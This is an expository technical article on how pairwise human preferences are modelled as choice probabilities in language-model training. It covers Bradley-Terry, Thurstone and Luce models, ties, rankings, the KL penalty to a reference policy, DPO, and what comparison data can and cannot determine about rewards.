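# Modelling Pairwise Preferences as Choice Probabilities, and the Role of the Reference Policy

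## What comparisons, rewards and reference policies are

Preference learning is a stage in the training of language models that uses human judgements of which of two texts is better. A developer gives the model a prompt, collects two responses and records which one a person prefers. After many such comparisons, the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of text people picked. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2023 it had become the central method for fine-tuning leading language models, according to Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

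A recorded choice shows only which of two responses was preferred. To learn from it, developers usually assume that every response has a hidden score and that a formula turns the scores into probabilities of choice. Most methods also penalise the trained model for moving away from the reference policy, a fixed copy of the model. The formula and the reference policy often appear in the same equation, which makes it easy to attribute the effects of one to the other.

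### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and a response is a text the model may give back. The model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the model assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt. Researchers call this assignment a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The notation π(y | x) means the probability that policy π gives response y to prompt x.

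In a comparison, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the usual reason for asking people to compare responses rather than score them: an evaluator cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph, but can reliably say which of two is better. "Reliably" overstates how well people judge text, since Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made a weaker claim, that people found comparisons easier to give in some domains and that these were just as useful for learning what people prefer.

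### Rewards and the probability of a choice

Annotators disagree with each other, and one annotator may choose differently on another day. A model of choice therefore has to predict a preference probability, the probability that an annotator picks one given response over another. The reward is the hidden score that explains this probability, a number r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. When the prompt is fixed, we write r(A) for the reward of response A.

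The commonest formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ takes any number and returns one between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is about 0.73, σ(2) is about 0.88, and σ(−1) is about 0.27. When the rewards are equal, either choice is equally likely. As the gap between them grows, the choice becomes closer to certain but never completely certain.

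Taking the log-odds reverses this calculation. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.73 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 and log-odds of about 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that an annotator picks A over B equal r(A) − r(B). An even split between annotators is therefore evidence, under this model, that the two rewards are nearly equal, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out. But the annotators may have split evenly because they overlooked a real difference in quality.

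The example used from here on has one prompt, say a question about why the sky is blue, and a model that can give only three responses. (A real policy spreads its probability over a vast number of texts.) Response A is a clear explanation, B is correct but muddled, and C is a stock phrase, which is the response the model is most likely to produce.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
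| A | 2 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 |

Given the rewards, annotators pick A over B with probability 0.73, B over C with probability 0.73, and A over C with probability 0.88. These probabilities don't depend on the last column, which gives the reference policy's probability of writing each text and sums to 1. A preference probability describes an annotator's choice between two texts they have already been shown. The reference policy is six times as likely to write C as A, yet nearly nine in ten annotators choose A when shown both.

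### A short history

The idea is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a law of comparative judgment, a way to use pairwise comparisons to place things such as the felt heaviness of weights or the quality of handwriting on a scale. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the logistic version in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce gave a general theory of choice among any number of options, which includes the logistic version as a special case. Christiano and colleagues brought the Bradley-Terry formula into deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Their annotators compared one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The training objective had no reference policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from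 Human Preferences* (2019) uses one. Its policy starts as a copy of a language model and is penalized for moving too far from the original. In 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

One method is to fit a reward and then optimise a policy against it. In the standard version, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, a developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on high-quality examples (supervised fine-tuning) and uses it to generate pairs of answers for annotators to judge. The developer then trains a second network, often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that outputs a single number, to assign rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward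 network scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards text that scores well. Casper and colleagues note that developers often repeat this process several times, collecting new judgements on the changed policy's responses. The method is complex because the developer must train more than one large network and keep generating text throughout.

The other route trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does this without a reward network or a reinforcement learning loop. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy, and takes larger steps on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning route at controlling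 sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. DPO still relies on the assumption about hidden rewards. As Xing remarks, no separate reward network is needed, but the loss still assumes that reward gaps determine choices through the Bradley-Terry formula.

Current practice mixes the two. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's technical report on a family of small open-weight models, describes training with an online variant of DPO. For each example, the developers sampled two responses from the current policy, and a separate reward model estimated the probability that each was the better one. The loss weights both possible outcomes by their estimated probabilities, whereas ordinary DPO treats one response as the winner and the other as the loser. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of loss and gives the example of a response with only a 55% estimated chance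 of winning, from which the policy learns a mild preference. The loss comes from the direct route, but a fitted reward model supplies the labels, so human judgement reaches the policy through that model.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

The standard measure of how far one policy has moved from another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy; then average these logarithms over the responses that the trained policy gives:

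KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Suppose a model can answer only yes or no. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the trained policy answers yes with probability 0.8. The divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19. It is zero only when the two policies agree, and it is not symmetric, since swapping the policies gives 0.22. The divergence grows large when the trained policy often gives answers that are improbable under the reference policy. If the reference policy answers no only one time in a hundred and the trained policy does so half the time, the divergence rises to about 1.6. If the reference policy gave "no" a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite whenever the trained policy gave it any probability above zero.

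With this measure in hand, the usual training objective is to choose the policy π that makes the following as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ).

The first term is the expected reward over prompts x and the responses y that π gives to them. The second is the penalty, averaged over the same prompts, and the KL weight β sets its strength. Rafailov and colleagues start from this objective, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form, with the supervised fine-tuned model as the usual reference policy. Because a model writes token by token, implementations often subtract β times the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities at each token, and add the reward once, at the end of the response.

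Three candidate policies from the example show the trade. Here "score" means expected reward minus β times the divergence.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL divergence | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even split (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Always A (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.77 |

At β = 1 the policy that always gives the best response comes last, because the reference policy so rarely writes it. At β = 0.1 it comes first. (None of the three is the exact optimum, which has a closed formula that reweights the reference probabilities by reward.)

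A developer may want to hold a model back from its highest-reward response because a fitted reward is an estimate, unlike the rewards in the example, which are true by stipulation. A policy that maximises the fitted reward alone may find text that scores well only because the estimate is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues say that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate. Another is to keep some variety in the responses and stop the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer, which would apply even if the reward were perfect.

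### Where a reference policy can act

The reference policy gets its name from its role as an anchor for the trained policy. The same model, or a closely related one, can also influence the outcome in two other places.

The reference policy may generate the responses that annotators compare. In the DPO procedure described by Rafailov and colleagues, both responses in a pair come from π_ref. If a developer does this in the example, drawing two responses independently and discarding identical pairs, about 67% of the remaining pairs set B against C, 22% set A against C, and only 11% set A against B. These shares are the comparison distribution, which is how often annotators see each pair. The comparison between A and B matters most for finding the best response, but it is the rarest in the data. The reference policy has changed how much evidence there is about each pair, but not the probability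 that A beats B when an annotator compares them. In the online method of *Ministral 3*, the current policy generates the responses, so the mix of pairs changes during training.

The remaining place is the annotator's taste. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour familiar text, which tends to be text to which a pretrained model assigns high probability. This raw pretrained model need not be the fine-tuned copy that serves as the anchor. The anchor may also differ from the model that wrote the responses, because developers often reuse comparisons that someone else collected.

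The plain Bradley-Terry formula computes a preference probability from two rewards, without a reference policy. If we reverse the reference column of the example, so that A has probability 0.6 and C has 0.1, annotators still pick A over C 88% of the time. The reversal changes the comparison distribution and the policy that the penalised objective favours, but not the preference probabilities. π_ref enters those probabilities only if we assume it influences annotators or rewrite the rewards in terms of a policy trained against π_ref.

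## Choosing a choice model for pairs and rankings

The Bradley-Terry formula uses the logistic function to turn two rewards into a preference probability, but many other curves also rise from 0 to 1. Psychologists arrived at the logistic formula for pairs in two ways. Luce started from a rule about how choices from a small set relate to choices from a larger one, while others started from Thurstone's idea that people compare noisy impressions. These assumptions start to matter in practice when annotators rank three or more responses, declare ties, or compare nearly identical texts.

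### A rule about choices

Suppose an annotator may pick one response from a set of any size. Luce's choice axiom links choices from the full set to choices from any smaller set S inside it:

P(A from the full set) = P(the pick falls in S) × P(A from S).

Bradley-Terry follows in a few lines. Write v(A) for the probability of picking A from the full set, and let S be the pair A and B. The pick falls in S with probability v(A) + v(B), so

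P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)).

The derivation excludes choices that are certain or impossible, so every v is positive and has a logarithm. Setting r = log v and dividing the top and bottom of v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)) by v(A) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Multiplying every v by the same positive constant doesn't change these probabilities, so the v values need not sum to 1, and the rewards are fixed only up to an added constant.

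In the running example, the rewards 2, 1 and 0 give v values of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. An annotator who sees all three responses picks A with probability 0.665, B with 0.245 and C with 0.090. The pair probabilities are the same as before: 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731 for A over B, 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.881 for A over C, and 0.731 again for B over C.

Removing C raises the probability of A from 0.665 to 0.731 and that of B from 0.245 to 0.269. A is 2.72 times as likely as B with or without C.

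Annotators often see only pairs, so there is no data on their choices from the full set. As *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* points out, Luce's axiom requires data on every possible set, while a product rule that Luce and Patrick Suppes gave in 1965 applies to pairs alone. Under that rule, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. In the example, 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39. Two of the three pair probabilities therefore determine the third, which a developer can check against data.

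### Noisy impressions

In Thurstone's account, an annotator's impression of a response equals the response's reward plus random noise, and the annotator picks the response with the larger impression. The choice probabilities then depend on how the noise is distributed.

The Gumbel distribution is one noise distribution that gives Bradley-Terry. Its curve looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail, and the noise falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). We can write the noise on A as −log Y(A), where Y(A) is the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate of one per unit of time. The impression of A is then r(A) − log Y(A), or log(v(A)/Y(A)), which exceeds the impression of B exactly when Y(A)/v(A) is smaller than Y(B)/v(B). Dividing Y(A) by v(A) gives the waiting time for an event with rate v(A), and the same holds for B. A is therefore chosen when its event happens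 before B's, which has probability v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)).

The same argument works with any number of clocks, so independent Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's rule for sets of any size. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley and asks whether any other noise would also reproduce the rule.

Bradley-Terry can hold for pairs even when the noise isn't Gumbel. Noise affects a choice between two responses only through the difference between their noises, so Bradley-Terry holds whenever that difference has a logistic distribution. The mathematician R. G. Laha showed in 1964 that some non-Gumbel distributions also have logistic differences. Yellott concedes that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on Laha's example, whose formula fills at least a page. But Yellott also proves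 that when annotators choose from triples as well as pairs, only Gumbel noise agrees with Luce's axiom, provided the noises are independent and share one distribution. A perfect Bradley-Terry fit on pairs therefore doesn't determine how the same annotators would choose among three responses.

The independence condition matters because an annotator's choices stay the same if a good mood raises every impression by the same amount. As Yellott notes, choices therefore cannot identify the noise distribution at all if the noises may be correlated.

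### Normal noise and learned noise

Thurstone himself used normal noise. In the simplest version of his model, which he called Case V, all responses have equally variable noise, and

P(A over B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / s ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noises. Suppose we choose s so that this model agrees with Bradley-Terry at a reward gap of 1, where both give 0.731. At a gap of 2, Thurstone's model gives 0.891 and Bradley-Terry 0.881. The curves separate only in the tails. At a gap of 6, the worse response wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 9,000 under Thurstone's model.

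Pair data rarely show which curve is right. Luce's 1959 book included a table in which the two models' predictions were almost identical. Yellott reports that both models, and a third based on thresholds, fitted a large set of comparisons that Dawkins published in 1969.

The choice therefore depends mostly on other considerations. Bradley-Terry is easier to use, since log-odds equal reward differences and the formula extends to rankings without integrals. It is also less sensitive to annotators' careless mistakes. Developers usually fit rewards using a penalty for each recorded choice, equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. If an annotator clicks the wrong response at a reward gap of 6, the penalty is 6.0 under Bradley-Terry and 9.1 under the matched normal model, and the difference grows quickly with the gap. Normal noise makes more sense where many small independent influences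 add up to an impression, or where the noises on different responses are correlated. Thurstone's general theory allows such correlations, but the probabilities for large sets then require high-dimensional integrals.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns the noise from data by giving each response a probability distribution over a finite scale of ratings. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. Bradley-Terry is the special case of continuous scores with Gumbel noise of a fixed shape. Unlike a single reward with fixed noise, a learned distribution can have two peaks, for instance when half the annotators love a response and half hate it.

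The evidence that this helps is mixed. The paper's 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, against 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. But the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the four, and the models differ in their underlying networks as well as in how they treat noise.

### Ties

Plain Bradley-Terry has no outcome for a tie, where an annotator finds two responses equally good. This may not matter if the interface forces a choice, because the annotator picks more or less at random and the probability comes out near a half. If the interface offers "no preference", the model needs a third outcome.

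Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compare two classic extensions. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge may fail to notice a small difference. In their model a response wins only if its impression exceeds the other's by a threshold α:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − α).

The probability that B beats A has the same form with the rewards swapped, and a tie takes whatever probability is left. Davidson (1970) instead wanted to preserve Luce's rule that the odds of A winning rather than B equal v(A)/v(B). He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which gives

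P(A beats B) = v(A) / ( v(A) + v(B) + 2ν√(v(A)v(B)) ),

with 2ν√(v(A)v(B)) over the same denominator for a tie. Setting α or ν to zero gives back Bradley-Terry. The figures below use the settings that Chen and colleagues chose, α = log 3 and ν = 1, under which two equally good responses tie half the time.

| Pair and model | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, Bradley-Terry | 0.731 | 0 | 0.269 |
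| A against B, Rao-Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| A against B, Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |
| A against C, Bradley-Terry | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 |
| A against C, Rao-Kupper | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 |
| A against C, Davidson | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 |

Discarding ties has different effects under the two models. Under Davidson's model, A wins 73.1% of the decided comparisons with B, exactly as in Bradley-Terry, so discarding ties wastes data but doesn't distort the rewards. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A wins 81% of the decided comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit to those alone would put the reward gap at 1.47 instead of the true value of 1. Rao-Kupper is the more natural choice if annotators declare ties because they can't perceive small differences. Davidson's model suits a developer who wants the decided comparisons to keep their Bradley-Terry form, for example to combine them with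 older data that have no ties.

Discarding ties is common practice. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 3, who dropped pairs of similar responses before applying DPO, and those of Qwen2, who used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred samples. To see what is lost by discarding ties, they built a version of DPO on each of the two tie models and tested both on translation and summarisation. For translation, they used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarisation, the data already included human comparisons, and they labelled as tied the pair for each prompt with the smallest reward gap under a DPO-trained model.

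Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data made the results worse at nearly every level of KL divergence from the reference policy. The two new versions, trained on the same pairs, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference policy. They also learned to recognise ties. On unseen translations, a classifier based on the Rao-Kupper model identified 33% of tied pairs when it used reward gaps from DPO trained on clear pairs, and 72% when it used gaps from the Rao-Kupper version. Its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%.

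No annotator declared these ties, so the experiments don't show which model better describes human indecision. Ordinary DPO was also trained on the tied pairs with one response arbitrarily marked as the winner, and that label, rather than the ties, may have caused the damage. The online variant of DPO in *Ministral 3* avoids such labels without adding a third outcome. Under its weighted loss, a pair with a 50% preference probability pulls the reward gap towards zero, much as a tie does.

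### Rankings

Annotators can also rank several responses to one prompt. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on, following Luce's rule each time. For a ranking of K responses from y₁ (best) to y_K (worst),

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K) = ∏ᵢ e^(r(yᵢ)) / ( e^(r(yᵢ)) + e^(r(yᵢ₊₁)) + … + e^(r(y_K)) ).

The last factor is always 1, since only one response is left. With two responses the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. In the example, the annotator picks A from all three with probability 0.665 and then B over C with probability 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

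Every pair inside such a ranking follows Bradley-Terry. A can finish above B in two ways: A comes first, or C comes first and A then beats B. If s is the sum of the three v values, the total probability is

v(A)/s + (v(C)/s) × v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)) = v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)).

In numbers, 0.665 + 0.090 × 0.731 = 0.731. The race gives the same result for rankings of any length, because the ranking is the order in which the clocks ring, and whether A's clock rings before B's doesn't depend on the other clocks.

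The pair probabilities alone, however, don't determine the ranking probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the three comparisons in the ranking A, B, C gives 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471, which is lower than the ranking's actual probability.

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Worst first | Product of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.216 | 0.173 |
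| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.009 |

The products add up to only 0.87. Multiplication treats the three comparisons as independent, so they can form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The two possible circles have a combined probability of 0.13, which is missing from the sum because no ranking contains a circle. Rescaling the products to sum to 1 doesn't help, since the ranking A, B, C would then get 0.54.

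The "worst first" column gives the probabilities when an annotator builds the ranking from the bottom, picking the worst response and then the worst of the rest, with Luce's rule applied to 1/v instead of v. The pair probabilities still match Bradley-Terry, but the probability of the ranking A, C, B rises from 0.179 to 0.216. Luce found that if an annotator picks the best and the worst from the same noisy impressions, no Thurstone model can satisfy his axiom for both kinds of choice unless all responses are equally good. Yellott explains that this is because the Gumbel distribution has a long right tail, which moves to the left when the scale is reversed. So instructions to annotators can affect which ranking model fits. Plackett-Luce matches an instruction to pick the best response first, and it may fit less well if annotators begin by crossing out the bad ones.

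### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A developer with rankings can fit rewards by maximising the Plackett-Luce probability of each whole ranking, or by splitting each ranking of K responses into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to those. OpenAI used the second method for InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the right rewards, even though the product of the pair probabilities is not the probability of the ranking. The result assumes that the annotators follow Plackett-Luce and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. With more data, the estimated weights then converge on the true ones whether the rankings are split or fitted whole, at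 least in the directions that the comparisons cover. For splitting, the error is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), with probability 1 − δ, where d is the number of features and n the number of rankings.

Splitting a ranking into pairs works because each pair has the correct probability when taken alone, so the gradients of the pairs' log-likelihoods average to zero at the true rewards. Multiplying the pair probabilities ignores the dependence between pairs from the same ranking, which makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it in large samples.

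The full ranking likelihood uses the data more efficiently. Zhu and colleagues prove that its estimates have a smaller variance when the number of rankings is large. Their error bound for smaller samples is worse for the full likelihood, with an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

In the simplest case, all the responses are equally good and each has its own reward to estimate. Splitting rankings into pairs then raises the variance by about 4% with three responses per ranking and 14% with nine. Overconfidence is a more serious risk. In the same case, a ranking of nine responses carries as much information as about 12 independent comparisons, but splitting it produces 36 pairs, so error bars that treat those pairs as independent will be far too narrow.

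Splitting also has an advantage that the efficiency results leave out, since they assume Plackett-Luce is true. It uses only the pair probabilities, so it still recovers the rewards if annotators rank from the bottom up in the way described above, whereas the full likelihood would fit the wrong formula. For short rankings, splitting seems the safer default, because it loses little efficiency and assumes less. The full likelihood becomes more attractive as rankings grow longer, if annotators choose the best response first. However, Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options at a time, because human memory and attention are limited.

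### Near-duplicates

Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other responses are available. Economists and psychologists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It fails most clearly when a set contains near-copies of one response.

If we add A′, a light paraphrase of A with the same reward of 2, to the three responses in the example, Luce's rule gives A and A′ a combined probability of 0.80 of being the annotator's first choice, up from 0.665 for A alone. The probability of B falls from 0.245 to 0.147. But an annotator who prefers the muddled answer to the clear one has no reason to change her mind when the clear one comes in two wordings. If she sees A and A′ as one option, the probability of B should stay at 0.245.

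The error comes from treating the noise as independent. Each copy gets its own random draw, and the better of two draws is more likely to win than a single draw. In reality, whatever led the annotator to underrate A would also lead her to underrate A′.

Yellott shows that Luce's rule handles one kind of duplication correctly. He imagines a person who may take one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or from a larger table with k identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should be the same at both tables. Luce's rule has this property, and within Thurstone's family of models only Gumbel noise guarantees it. Copying every response equally therefore leaves the chance of choosing each kind of response unchanged, but copying only one of them distorts these chances. A policy that strongly favours one answer will produce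 such an uneven set, with several versions of that answer and single examples of the others.

Near-duplicates can make Bradley-Terry's predictions wrong even when annotators see only two responses at a time. Let A″ be A with one spelling mistake corrected, and suppose annotators who compare the two notice the correction and pick A″ 95% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, this implies a reward gap of 2.9. Since A is already 1 ahead of B, A″ must be 3.9 ahead, and the model predicts that annotators will choose it over B 98% of the time. But correcting a typo would hardly change the comparison with B, so the true figure is probably still close to the 73% for A. The correction matters much more between A″ and A because nearly identical texts make similar impressions, which means the noise mostly cancels and a tiny difference determines the choice.

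A developer can reduce the problem by removing near-copies before annotation, or by using a version of Thurstone's model in which similar responses share noise. That model requires a measure of similarity and computing the integrals that Bradley-Terry avoids.

### Transitivity

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Since annotators' choices vary, models of choice use probabilistic versions of this condition. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A also beats C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, the strong version requires the probability that A beats C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities.

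Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce satisfy both conditions and are much stricter than either. In the example, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.731. Weak transitivity requires only that A beat C with probability at least 0.5, and strong transitivity requires at least 0.731. Bradley-Terry requires exactly 0.881, and the matched Thurstone model 0.891. Annotators who picked A over C 80% of the time would satisfy strong transitivity, but neither model would fit their choices.

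Pooling judgements from different people can break even the weak condition. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of these comparisons gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. Changing from Gumbel to normal noise won't help, because in every model that adds independent noise from one common distribution to a single reward for each response, the response with the higher reward wins more than half the time. To reproduce the cycle, A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

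## Fitting a reward and knowing what the data determine

Suppose now that no such cycle occurs and that annotators choose exactly as Bradley-Terry describes. (The next section covers what a fitted reward means when they don't.) Even then, a developer cannot determine some facts about the rewards from any number of labels, and can determine others only slowly as labels accumulate.

### How one label moves two rewards

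The developer fits the rewards by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which adds up the logarithmic penalties for all the recorded choices. If annotators chose response wᵢ over response lᵢ on prompt xᵢ, it is

L(r) = − Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ) ).

Let p be the probability that the current rewards give to one recorded choice. The derivative of that choice's loss term is −(1 − p) with respect to the chosen reward and +(1 − p) with respect to the rejected one. A gradient descent step therefore raises the chosen reward by 1 − p times the step size and lowers the rejected reward by the same amount. These changes are largest when the choice is surprising, with p near 0, and shrink toward zero as p approaches 1.

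In the running example, if all rewards start at zero, a label for A over C raises A's reward by half a step and lowers C's by the same amount. Once the rewards have reached 2, 1 and 0, the same label moves each of the two rewards by only 0.12 of a step, while a label for C over A moves each by 0.88 of a step in the opposite direction. Annotators pick A over C 88% of the time, so these updates cancel on average. The fit settles when each response's number of wins in the data equals the number predicted from the rewards.

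When each response has its own reward parameter, the loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. A reward network doesn't have this guarantee. It also computes every reward from the same weights, so training on a label for one pair changes the rewards of texts that no annotator has compared.

### The prompt shift

Each label raises one reward and lowers another on the same prompt by the same amount. If each response has its own reward, training therefore never changes the sum of the rewards on a prompt, so their overall level depends only on where they started. If the three rewards in the example all start at 0, they end at 1, 0 and −1. If they all start at 10, they end at 11, 10 and 9.

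Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a prompt shift, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same choices and favour the same policy. Each proof takes a line:

1. r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + f(x) − r(x, B) − f(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B), so no preference probability changes.
2. E[r′] − β·KL = (E[r] − β·KL) + E[f(x)], and the last term is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change.

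The first result extends to Plackett-Luce rankings, because the shift multiplies the numerator and denominator of every factor by e^(f(x)). Conversely, two rewards that give the same preference probabilities for a prompt can differ only by a shift, because the log-odds equal reward differences. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine the reward differences within each prompt but not the reward's absolute level.

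The arbitrary shift in each prompt's rewards does not affect a policy trained on them, but it may affect other uses of the reward. Suppose a fitted network gives a reward of 2 to the best answer about the sky and 5 to an answer about taxes. No comparison in the data shows that the tax answer is better. A developer who discards every training example with a reward below 3 is therefore filtering partly on the shift. The shift also affects a comparison between the average reward on coding prompts and the average on poetry prompts. Comparing two models on the same prompts is safe because the shift cancels.

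To get a single answer, developers add a convention. The usual ones give these rewards in the example:

| Convention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response (here C) has reward 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain average is 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average under the reference policy is 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The values e^r sum to 1 | −0.41 | −1.41 | −2.41 |

Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work set the average reward to zero on each prompt to reduce variance. This makes the rewards unique but not comparable across prompts, since a prompt with three superb answers then has the same average as a prompt with three terrible ones. The third row uses the reference policy only to choose the zero point.

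*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general account. It covers sequences in which each step has its own reward and annotators judge the discounted total. For a language model, the starting state would be the prompt and each step would be a token. The paper proves that even unlimited noisy comparisons of whole sequences can't determine the rewards of steps that can never occur. They also can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by a redistribution among steps that changes every total by the same constant. So even a perfect fit to comparisons of whole responses doesn't determine how much credit each token deserves.

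In their setting, annotators may compare sequences with different starting states, so the constant must be the same everywhere. Annotators of language models compare responses to one prompt at a time, so the constant can vary with the prompt. Skalse and colleagues also show that the ambiguity about possible steps disappears if annotators can compare fragments of any length, including an empty one. The empty fragment has a total reward of zero, so comparisons with it fix the level of the reward.

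### Rewards in units of annotator noise

Reward differences have a unit, and the annotators' noise sets it. Let u(A) be the value of a response on some scale that exists apart from the annotators, and let the annotator sharpness k measure how strongly a difference in value moves their choices:

P(A over B) = σ( k·(u(A) − u(B)) ).

The fitted reward difference is k·(u(A) − u(B)), where u measures how good a response is and k measures how sharply annotators distinguish better responses from worse ones. Comparison data don't determine k and u(A) − u(B) separately. If A is one unit better than B, annotators with k = 1 pick A 73% of the time, and the fitted difference is 1. For the same two responses, annotators with k = 2 pick A 88% of the time, and the fitted difference is 2.

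The change of scale matters for the penalised objective. Doubling every reward turns E[r] − β·KL into 2·E[r] − β·KL, which has the same best policy as E[r] − (β/2)·KL. If a developer hires more careful annotators and the fitted rewards double, keeping β fixed in effect halves the penalty. Sharpness may also differ between prompts. If annotators are sharper on arithmetic than on poetry, a reward gap of 1 represents a smaller difference in value on the arithmetic prompts. Comparing gaps across prompts therefore requires assuming equal sharpness, even after the shift has cancelled.

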